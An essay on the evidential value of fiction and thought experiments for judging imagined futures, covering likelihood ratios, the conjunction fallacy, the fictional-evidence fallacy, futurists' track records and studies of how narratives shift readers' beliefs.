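# How Much Stories and Thought Experiments Can Tell Us About a Good Future

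## What it means for a story to count as evidence

People form many of their opinions about distant futures from stories. A reader might finish a novel about a future in which everyone is healthy, comfortable and content, and conclude that such a future would be bad. Nobody has lived in these societies, so novels, films and philosophers' thought experiments have to substitute for experience.

The reader in this example has read a novelist's invented description of a contented society, pictured it, and disliked it, but has never observed such a society. To conclude that such a future would be bad, the reader has to assume that a real society of this kind would resemble the one in the book. They also have to assume that they dislike it because something is wrong with life there, and not just because it is strange or dull to read about. Both assumptions may be true, but the book alone doesn't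 establish either.

### Three uses of an imagined case

An invented case can show that something is possible, help predict what will happen, or prompt a judgement about whether some state of affairs would be good. A case that works well for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

It matters least that a story is invented when the story is used to show that something is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) summarises a famous example that Edmund Gettier gave in 1963. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't seem to know it. If so, knowledge can't simply be justified true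 belief. It makes no difference that Smith never existed, because one possible exception is enough to refute a claim about what must always hold. A novel could provide such an exception to the claim that any society of contented people must be a good one.

Being able to describe something doesn't prove that it could exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) recounts an argument from the Roman poet Lucretius. If someone throws a spear at the supposed edge of the universe, either it flies through, in which case that wasn't the edge, or something stops it, and whatever stopped it must itself be in space. Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. The argument is very persuasive, but it fails because a space can be finite and have no edge, as a circle does in one dimension. Lucretius left out an option that he couldn't picture. Similarly, a novelist can describe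 a society that runs without any visible labour, and readers may not notice that such a society couldn't function.

A prediction needs some reason to think one outcome more likely than another, and a made-up event doesn't provide one. A novelist who writes that universal comfort led to apathy has chosen a plot. The choice may reflect shrewd observation of real people, but then the observation is the evidence. Vidmar, in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction*, argues against sceptics who hold that literature can at best supply hypotheses and never knowledge. Whether or not the sceptics' view holds in general, it seems about right for what novels offer a forecaster.

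Judgements of value don't require the case to be real. If questions of value have answers, we can ask whether a certain kind of society would be good even if no such society ever exists. The worth of these judgements as evidence depends on whether the reader has judged the case as described and whether the judgement deserves trust.

The reader's conclusion about the contented future combines a prediction with an evaluation, and both are uncertain. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) makes this point about a proposal to raise human intelligence safely, and calls the problem a "double epistemic predicament". Nobody can know what the long-term consequences would be, and even someone who knew all of them might find it hard to say whether they were good on balance. Bostrom and Ord think the same is true of a decision to marry or to back a major social reform. People therefore have to rely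 on intuitive judgement, and removing a strong bias from that judgement, such as a bias towards existing arrangements, will sometimes improve it more than collecting further facts.

The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse. Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, describes two people who disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. Two readers of the novel might likewise agree about what is valuable but disagree about whether its future is good, because one assumes that the contented citizens have close friends and the other assumes that they don't.

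### Intuitions, thought experiments and ideal societies

An *intuition* is a judgement made without conscious reasoning. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly, for a state in which a proposition seems true whether or not the person believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows that they match. Similarly, a reader of fiction could accept every argument for the contented future and still find that it seems bad.

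Philosophers disagree about whether they use intuitions as evidence. Climenhaga (2018), in *Intuitions are Used as Evidence in Philosophy*, argues that they do, because they tend to believe what they find intuitive, try to explain away intuitions that conflict with their theories, and reject a theory more confidently when several quite different counterexamples count against it. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch argue that the famous discussions, read closely, contain arguments and few appeals to intuition.

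Part of the trouble is that "the intuition" can mean either the fact that a claim seems true to someone or the claim itself. It is hard to dispute that the reader disliked the novel's world, but whether that world is bad is still in question. On the usual view, as Bedke describes it, having an intuition gives defeasible support to the claim, meaning support that further information can cancel.

A *thought experiment* is an imagined case used to test a claim or draw out a judgement. Typically, a person imagines a situation, follows what happens in it and draws a conclusion. The best-known one about contentment is Robert Nozick's experience machine of 1974, a device that would give its user the most pleasant experiences possible, indistinguishable from real life. Stuart reasons in *Thought Experiments* (2020) that if pleasure were all there is to a happy life, everyone should want to plug in,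 yet most people would refuse. He suggests that connections to real people and events may matter too. He is right to be tentative, because people could refuse for other reasons, including fear of the machine. Daniel Dennett calls cases built to produce a strong intuition in favour of a thesis "intuition pumps".

Thomas More coined the word *utopia* in his 1516 book, but it became the name of a literary genre only in the nineteenth century, according to Fitting's *A Short History of Utopian Studies* (2009). The word is a pun on the Greek for "good place" and "no place" (Perlego, *Utopia vs. Dystopia*, 2023). A utopia is a described society presented as ideal or far better than the writer's own. Under the scholar Lyman Tower Sargent's similar definition, a society counts as a utopia if its author *intended* readers of the time to see it as considerably better than theirs. Because an author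 can intend this and be wrong about whether the society is better, a separate word, *eutopia*, is useful for a future that really is very good, whether or not its description appeals to us.

A *dystopia* is a described society presented as bad, even if its rulers call it ideal, as they do in the World State of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. If the novelist in the opening example presents the contented society as bad, the society in the book is a dystopia. That does not settle whether a real society of that kind would be a eutopia.

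Readers haven't always had a reason to treat such books as forecasts. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites the historians Frank and Fritzie Manuel, who argue that utopian writing changed when authors moved from describing a better place to describing a better time. After that change, an imaginary society was a guess about what was coming as well as something to compare with one's own.

### How a novel differs from a philosopher's case

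The experience machine takes only a few sentences to describe, compared with a few hundred pages for a novel about a contented society. Milligan (2019), in *Thought Experiments and Novels*, calls thought experiments "impoverished narratives" and gives a deliberately crude example. You enter a room where one device is about to crush a baby and another is about to flush away several embryos, and you have time to switch off only one. The reader learns little else, but this is enough for Milligan's purposes, since almost anyone will save the baby and may discover that they don't value each embryo as highly as an infant.

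Novels have looser purposes than thought experiments. In Milligan's view, a thought experiment fails unless it brings out a general judgement, contributes to an argument or sharpens a concept. A novel can do none of these and still teach its readers something, such as how to attend to other people. He takes part of his contrast from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who complains that philosophers' schematic examples lack "the particularity, the emotive appeal, the absorbing plottedness" of good fiction.

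De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, think that detail is an advantage when the subject is the future. People who imagine distant events tend to keep the essential features and drop the context, so they overestimate how good or bad those events would be. Details that seem irrelevant help readers imagine ordinary days again. The paper's example is Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War*, in which soldiers fight for a few months of their own time while centuries pass on Earth, and food prices, medicine and language grow less familiar to them after every tour of duty.

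But detail makes it harder to control what varies between cases. Bedke sets out two simpler cases. In one, you can flip a switch to send a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The numbers are the same in both, so if your verdict changes, the likely cause is how the one person dies.

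De Smedt and De Cruz offer an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* as a richer treatment of the same problem. The leaders of the last human survivors suspect that a liner carrying 1,345 passengers is letting the enemy track their fleet, and they destroy it. The pursuit stops, and 47,973 people live. The choice weighs more on a viewer than a trolley case does, but nobody in the story knows whether the passengers were still on board. The original script had the pilots see people inside, but the network objected, and the broadcast version showed only ambiguous movement behind the portholes. A viewer who approves of the decision might think it right to kill 1,345 people to save 47,973, or might be hoping that the ship was empty, or might be responding to the fact that the gamble paid off.

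In *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, Borstner and Todorović reject the idea that fictions are simply long thought experiments, because fictions contain variables that a good experiment has to leave out. A novel about a contented society also includes a government, a history, manners and a narrator's tone of voice, and the reader's dislike could attach to any of them. The experience machine isolates contentment much better, but it tells the reader almost nothing about what daily life there would be like.

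### How far a reaction should move anyone

Suppose the reader has dealt with all this and simply reports the dislike. The standard measure of how much that report should count is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* uses a murder as an example. If Professor Plum would have used a knife with 25% probability and Mrs White with 5%, then finding a knife wound favours Plum over White by a factor of five. The forensic statisticians Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) consider the likelihood ratio the best available measure of the value of evidence in court.

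Multiplying the ratio by the odds you started with gives your new odds, as *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* explains. Suppose, using invented figures, that readers dislike a bad world 90% of the time and a good but strange one 60% of the time. Before reading the novel, you think its world is as likely to be bad as good, which is odds of 1 to 1. Then you read the novel and dislike its world.

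1 × (0.90 ÷ 0.60) = 1.5

The new odds that the world is bad are 1.5 to 1, or 3 to 2, so your probability has risen from 50% to 60%. The story is some evidence, but 60% is well below the confidence people usually have after reading a dystopia.

The 90% figure means very little by itself, because we also need to know how often readers dislike good worlds. If they did so only 10% of the time, the same reaction would have a likelihood ratio of 9, which would take you from even odds to a 90% chance that the world is bad. So most of the argument has to be about how often people recoil from good things that are unfamiliar.

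With the original figures, liking the world would be stronger evidence than disliking it. Readers like a bad world 10% of the time and a good one 40% of the time, so liking a world multiplies the odds that it is good by four, raising a 50% probability to 80%.

Agreement among readers adds less evidence than their number suggests, because readers who share a culture and have read the same book don't react independently. If each reaction had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, two independent reactions would have a combined ratio of 2.25, and five would have about 7.6. But if the same unfamiliarity puts all five readers off, the fifth reaction adds very little to the first.

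### The steps from story to verdict

Before a reader can dislike a fictional world, an author has to choose that world and describe it. The reader then imagines it, predicts how life in it would feel, and judges it. Something can go wrong at each step.

The author's choice creates a *selection effect*, a distortion that occurs because some cases are more likely than others to reach us. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* explains it with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington: if your net can't hold fish under six inches, you can't infer from a catch of large fish whether the pond contains small ones. Similarly, if good societies make poor plots, we can't infer from their rarity in novels whether they could exist.

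The reader may fail to imagine the world as written, perhaps by adding unhappiness that the text rules out without noticing. Even if they then judge well, they are judging a different world. Or the reader may picture the world accurately but mispredict life in it, by imagining the shock of arriving there instead of the experience of having grown up there. The reader may also judge that life by something other than its value, such as how much it differs from their own.

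An error at any step weakens the verdict without showing that it's false. In the example, most of these errors raise the share of good worlds that readers would dislike. If that share rises from 60% to 90%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the dislike is no longer evidence about whether the world is bad. An author who makes a bad society charming also lowers the ratio, by reducing the share of bad worlds that readers dislike.

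## Stories as forecasts and the fallacy of fictional evidence

The reader who rejects a contented future because of a novel is partly making a forecast, and people often forecast technology from stories in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, complains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he tries to introduce advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He calls this generalising from *fictional evidence*, which means treating invented events as if they had really happened.

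The people he criticises can reasonably reply that a science fiction writer has already put some thought into the future, so they may as well start from that work instead of from nothing. They aren't claiming that the films are true.

### Why a plot makes a poor forecast

Part of Yudkowsky's answer is that writers choose events that hold an audience, which aren't necessarily the likely ones. He takes an example from Nick Bostrom, who asks in *Existential Risks* (2002) when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we'll find the dull scenario far-fetched just because we have rarely seen it. Bostrom calls this "good-story bias" and suggests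 moving some of our confidence from dramatic hypotheses to boring ones. His argument depends on films shaping our expectations, but he doesn't measure how much they do, and says only that the bias could be powerful.

Yudkowsky thinks that marking down whatever is exciting wouldn't be enough to correct for this, because a story has to follow a single line of events. A forecaster can say that the stock market has a 60% chance of rising and a 40% chance of falling, but a novelist has to pick one. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus with 45% probability. An author can't say "I don't know", even about the colour of someone's earrings, though the characters can be ignorant.

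Letting chance decide what happens in a story doesn't solve the problem either. One reader of the essay had tried writing fiction by the rules of a role-playing game, and Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the problem is what the audience learns from the story, not how the writer chose the events. If you roll a ten-sided die, get a seven and announce that the market will fall, your listeners still don't know that you thought a rise was more likely.

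A story's title stands for many invented details at once. *The Matrix* includes intelligent machines, a long war that humans lose, and people living in capsules, but "Will AI be like *The Matrix*?" sounds like a question about one thing. Journalists ask Yudkowsky whether the future will be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.*, and if he picks either, he accepts that the future will be like one of the two.

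### What each added detail costs

Yudkowsky calls the *Matrix* scenario a "100-bit proposition". A bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, so each bit doubles the odds. A proposition needs 100 bits to reach even odds if it starts at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 1 to 1,270,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000. The odds then improve as follows:

- After 98 bits: 2⁹⁸ to 2¹⁰⁰, or 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%)
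- After 100 bits: 1 to 1 (50%)
- After 105 bits: 32 to 1 (97%)

Raising the scenario's probability to 20% takes 98 bits of evidence, and raising it from there to 97% takes only seven more. Nearly all the evidence is needed to single out this scenario, among all the possible ones, as worth asking about. Someone who opens a discussion with "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" acts as if somebody had already supplied the 98 bits. A reader's dislike of a fictional world, using the invented likelihood ratio of 1.5 from the previous section, provides about 0.6 of a bit.

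Yudkowsky uses the figure of 100 as an illustration and doesn't derive it. The right number depends on how much of the film you mean. "Machines might deceive people about their surroundings" needs far fewer bits than the full plot, but it leaves out the war and the capsules, and you can make that claim without mentioning the film.

If a novel's future depends on ten independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024.

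(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

If a story about the future contains ten independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about one in 1,000. Even if each detail had a 90% chance, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time.

The 1-in-1,000 figure assumes that the ten details are independent, but good novelists work hard to make their details fit together. Suppose the first detail has a 50% chance, and each of the other nine has a 90% chance once the earlier ones are true. The chance of all ten is then 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%. So a coherent novel can be much more probable than 1 in 1,000, though it can't be more probable than its least probable detail.

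A full description of last year's events would have looked very improbable the year before, so improbability alone is a weak criticism of a story. It matters more whether readers notice the improbability, and there is good evidence that they often don't.

### When more detail seems more likely

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 undergraduates a short description of a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, she studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call it the *conjunction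 fallacy* when people judge a combination of claims more probable than one of the claims in it.

Tversky and Kahneman think the students were judging how well each statement fitted Linda. "Bank teller" doesn't fit her, and adding feminism improves the match. In a separate test, they asked 58 students to choose between an argument from logic and one from resemblance, and 65% found the second more convincing.

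The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". To test this, Tversky and Kahneman reworded the statement to explicitly cover both feminist and non-feminist bank tellers, and 57% of a new group of 75 still rated the combination higher. They also asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the combination. Collins quotes a further reply to the objection in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. In one version of the experiment, each student saw only one of the two statements in a list, so the contrast between the two couldn't mislead them. The average rank was 3.3 for "feminist bank teller" and 4.4 for "bank teller", where 1 means most probable.

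The error rate can fall well below 85%, depending on the wording of the question and the training of the people answering it. Some psychologists explain the results by how people interpret ordinary language, and the error largely disappears when the question concerns numbers of people instead of probabilities. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the mistake when they rated the statements.

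Expertise in the subject gave less protection. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients, and shortness of breath is typical. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. When asked whether they had read the single symptom as the patient's only one, 60 of 62 doctors said no.

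In the experiment most like a plot, run in October 1980, 93 people were asked to suppose that Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, would reach the next year's final. Of them, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. Losing a set seems out of character for a champion, and the comeback makes it seem more plausible. Novelists do much the same when they follow an unlikely event with a satisfying outcome.

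None of these experiments used a novel or a film, and a few lines about Linda are very different from 300 pages about a society. Still, Tversky and Kahneman propose that the error comes from a good fit between a detail and a character, and fiction is full of details that fit its characters. A sceptic might therefore expect readers of novels to be at least as prone to the error as readers of a five-line sketch, but the percentages from these experiments can't be assumed to apply to novels.

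### Films remembered as cases

Ease of recall also distorts estimates. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, and the median guess was 13.4. When they asked other people about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, the median guess was 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. The first group guessed higher because words ending in "-ing" come to mind more easily.

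Yudkowsky thinks that films affect people in a similar way. People who had seen the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, so they clearly hadn't taken them as prophecy. But when he asks them to suppose that someone builds a very intelligent AI, they answer, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" To him, they sound as if they were talking about a war in a fourteenth-century Italian city. He thinks they remember the film as though it were a historical case, even though they don't believe it. This is his impression from conversations, and it would take experiments to find out whether stories change beliefs.

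At a legal conference in Ottawa in June 2007, senior judges were discussing torture and terrorism law when a Canadian judge remarked that security agencies thankfully don't ask what Jack Bauer would do. Bauer, the hero of the television series *24*, is an agent who tortures suspects to stop terrorist attacks. According to the Globe and Mail's report, which In These Times' *Antonin Scalia Studies Law at the Jack Bauer School of Torture Justification* reproduces, the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia defended Bauer. "Jack Bauer saved Los Angeles," he said, and asked whether any jury would convict him. Harper's *Nino Scalia Your Hairshirt Is Showing* (2008) accused Scalia of using a fictional hero as an authority for his views on torture.

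That is a little unfair. The fuller quotation in Sullivan's *Scalia and Torture* (2007) ends with Scalia saying that the real question is "whether we believe in these absolutes". Read this way, Bauer is a thought experiment that asks whether the law should still punish a torturer if torturing one person really would save hundreds of thousands. It doesn't matter that Bauer, like Gettier's Smith, never existed, because anyone who answers no has given up the view that the law should punish torture in every case.

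But Scalia also argued, according to the same report, that federal agents need latitude in times of great crisis. How much latitude they need depends on how often an agent has the right suspect, how often torture produces true information, and how often nothing else would have worked. The scriptwriters of *24* decided all of this, which is easy to forget when we hear that Bauer "saved Los Angeles." His success therefore gives a judge no information about these frequencies.

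### What an author's guess is worth

Yudkowsky allows that a novel may be some evidence of what its author expects. He describes a discussion in which someone cited Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to increase intelligence much, since its most technologically advanced traveller, Tunç Blumenthal, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky started to object that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries as if they were real. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might or might not include his honest forecast.

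An author's choice is therefore a kind of testimony, usually weak. Its strength depends on how much more likely Vinge was to write the character this way if he believed that such interfaces do little than if he didn't. If the plot needed a weakened traveller anyway, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the choice is almost no evidence. Some authors deny that their stories are testimony about the future. According to the Big Issue, Asimov did so and described how he had predicted in his story "Everest" that no climber would conquer the mountain, only for it to be published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top.

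Testimony deserves more weight when it comes from people with a good record. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky commissioned the research group Arb to check the predictions of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction, picked out predictions about technology and judged whether each had come true. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous results. The figures in the economy and culture column are Karnofsky's totals minus his figures for technical capability.

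| Author | All predictions correct | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy and culture | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky finds Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor, and concludes that as a group they were mediocre but far from clueless.

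These numbers should be treated with care, partly because nobody knows what hit rate a sensible person would have achieved on the same questions. Some of the scoring also looks doubtful. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come in much less than fifty years was counted as a miss. Another commenter, Chris Lons, suspects that writers join the "Big Three" partly because their ideas aged well, which would be a selection effect.

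Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* is much more pessimistic. Luu assessed people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records, with 7% accuracy for the inventor Ray Kurzweil and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. Kurzweil, however, claims 86% accuracy, and a 2013 project that Karnofsky cites found that about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false. These assessments used different lists of predictions, and the range from 7% to 86% for one man suggests that scores depend heavily on the choice of list and the strictness of the judge.

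The column on the economy and culture is the most relevant to judging a contented future, and all three writers did worse there than on technical capability. *Futurism's Track Record* gives a similar impression that past futurists were generally fairly good at predicting what would become technically feasible, too optimistic about dates, and bad at foreseeing long-term social consequences. "Universal comfort will make people apathetic" is a forecast of a social consequence. Arb deliberately left out the writers' fiction, where plots serve purposes other than accurate prediction, so the table measures how well they guessed when they were trying to be right.

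### Stories as hypotheses

A better defence of science fiction is that it gives readers possibilities they wouldn't have thought of. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that people who never read any tend to imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, because they haven't met a hundred alternatives. This benefit is real but varies by subject. Another commenter had collected stories about enhanced intelligence and was surprised by how few useful ideas they contained about its effects. He was also writing a paper on self-replicating machines that destroy civilisations, an idea familiar from Fred Saberhagen's novels. He planned to credit Saberhagen with the concept but not to use the novels in his argument.

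The right way to use a story as a hypothesis seems to be to consider the possibility it describes and look for evidence elsewhere. Yudkowsky worries that in practice people remember the story and neglect the other possibilities. He thinks the worst effect of borrowing other people's imaginations is that we stop using our own.

Scenario planners write several incompatible futures and ask how a proposed policy would fare in each. Because the stories contradict each other, it is hard to mistake any one of them for history. The set can still mislead if all the stories share an assumption, and even a good set leaves out most of the possibilities. If four detailed scenarios have a 5% chance each, there is an 80% chance that something else happens. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a future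 in detail produces specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even when each is unlikely.

Lifland helped to write a story of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), in which an invented company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research. The story has two endings. Unlike a novelist, the team published probabilities alongside it, and they have kept comparing it with events. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, sharply shortened their forecasts. Using estimates from the evaluation group METR, they calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. Even under their most aggressive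 model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Even with published probabilities, the story could still mislead readers. In November 2025 the team added a note to *AI 2027* to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

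## How stories change what readers believe

Yudkowsky suspects that people remember films as though they were historical cases. Psychologists can test a version of this by putting a false statement in a story and checking whether readers believe it afterwards.

In 1991, Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice had people read *The Kidnapping*, a story about a prank kidnapping. Its characters discuss whether mental illness is contagious and whether brushing is good for your teeth. Readers who had seen the false version of a claim took longer to judge whether it was true in the real world, according to Appel and Richter's *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007).

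Readers can pick up false information from fiction. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories that contained information about the real world, and then a general knowledge test. In three experiments, people used the stories to answer the questions, even when a story contradicted a fairly well-known fact. *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) tested ways to prevent this. Warning students that the stories contained errors made no difference, and neither did using easier stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes. A third experiment reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

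Correct facts in the stories also improved people's answers. The readers' beliefs became more or less accurate depending on what the author had written.

### Absorption in a story

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) propose that stories change beliefs by absorbing the reader. In this state, which they call *transportation*, the reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on the story's events, so that some real-world facts become harder to bring to mind. They measure it with 15 questions, such as whether the reader's mind wandered.

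In their first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The story implies, without arguing for either claim, that such attacks are common and that psychiatric patients need supervision. The half of the students who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more frequent than the other half did, by about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). They were also keener to restrict patients' freedom, though that difference could more easily have been chance.

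Green and Brock also tested whether people who already fear violence find a murder story more gripping. They recorded the beliefs of another 50 students five to nine weeks before the students read the story, and those beliefs didn't predict absorption. They also tried to reduce absorption by telling some readers to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader. At first this barely worked, and several students admitted that they had got caught up in the story and forgotten to look. A fourth experiment, with 258 students, used clearer instructions and a gentler story about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg. This time, readers given the word task were less absorbed, and their beliefs were less in line with the story.

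Green and Brock told some readers that the murder story was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story from a magazine. In the third experiment, with 274 students, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. These labels generally made no difference to how absorbed readers were or what they believed afterwards.

Many of the students hadn't taken in the label, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that readers treat fiction as fact. In the third experiment, 91 of the 269 students whose answers counted got the label wrong, even though it appeared on every page. Among students in the second experiment who remembered the label correctly, those who thought the murder was real wanted tighter restrictions on patients than those who thought it was invented. In the first experiment, however, the students who correctly remembered that they had read fiction gave the higher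 estimates of violence. Someone who picks up a novel knows that it is a novel, so the results from students who remembered the label are the most relevant, and those results are inconsistent.

Absorption may make stories more persuasive because absorbed readers argue back less. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert holds that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it, and a reader who is enjoying a story has little reason to make that effort. In their second experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back through the murder story and circle anything that seemed false. The less absorbed students circled 10.5 passages on average, while the more absorbed students circled 4.1. This fits the explanation, but noticing passages that seemed false could also have kept students from becoming absorbed.

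### Whether the effect grows with time

If readers discount a claim because it comes from a story, they should stop discounting it once they forget where they read it. The claim would then become more persuasive over time, which psychologists call a *sleeper effect*.

Appel and Richter tested for this with 81 people in Cologne. They moved *The Kidnapping* to Heidelberg, added a love story, and wrote two versions, each with eight true and eight false statements about the real world. A statement that was true in one version ("exercise strengthens your heart and lungs") was false in the other. Fifty-eight participants read one of the versions, and 23 read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated their beliefs right after reading, and the other half two weeks later.

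Appel and Richter found that reading a false statement reduced people's agreement with the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately afterward, and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Reading true statements had no significant effect at either time.

Their explanation is that an absorbed reader stores the events of a story with sights and feelings attached, much like events they have lived through, but stores very little about the source. The events therefore stay in memory after the source has faded. There is some separate evidence for each part of this explanation. Marsh, Meade and Roediger found that people were worse at tracing information back to a story after a week. In a 1994 study by Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann, examples of carjackings distorted people's picture of the crime more after a week than they had at first.

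But the experiment is weaker evidence for a sleeper effect than the paper's title suggests. Different people answered at the two times, so the experiment didn't show any one reader's belief growing. The significant result was that the gap between the effects of true and false statements widened, partly because of the true ones. Going by the standard errors in the paper, the increase from 0.34 to 0.61 is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so on its own it could easily be chance. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether readers had forgotten the source. They suggest testing this by reminding people of the source before they answer, which should make the sleeper effect disappear if forgetting causes it.

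Later research mostly suggests that the effects fade. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, found that effects shrank in almost all the studies that measured them both early and late, although some were still detectable after more than a year. They looked only at radio, television and film, so this isn't a direct repeat of an experiment with a 19-page printed story. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a novel's influence grows after someone finishes reading it.

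### How large the effect is

In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled the results of many studies. Across 37 comparisons with 7,376 people, they found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it. The correlation for attitudes was 0.19.

A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations if the two groups are the same size. At that size, the average reader of a story would hold the belief it suggests more strongly than about 63% of people who haven't read it, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. This effect is modest overall, though large for a leisure activity.

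These figures mix fiction with true stories, and Braddock and Dillard got mixed results when they tried to separate the two. According to The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?*, true stories had a significant effect on beliefs in their data and fictional ones didn't. It adds that Dubourg and Baumard reviewed the evidence and concluded that we should assume fiction doesn't change beliefs until clearer evidence shows it does. Their conclusion seems too strong given the experiments with planted falsehoods, though those mostly tested incidental facts that readers had little reason to care about.

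*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* is also discouraging for anyone who wants to apply these results to novels. It pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of only 0.063 between narrative and persuasion. Audio and video stories had significant effects, but printed ones didn't.

Rahmani and colleagues have the largest sample so far. Their main analysis pools 63 comparisons between people who heard or watched a story and people who got nothing or something irrelevant. Stories moved people by 0.24 standard deviations overall and moved beliefs by 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.55). Films and programmes made only to entertain had as much effect as those designed to persuade.

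The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but 0.11 in field studies, and the field estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Unlike laboratory participants, people at home can stop watching. The averages may be a little too high. When it was unclear which way a story should push its audience, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the change but not its direction, so random noise counted as persuasion.

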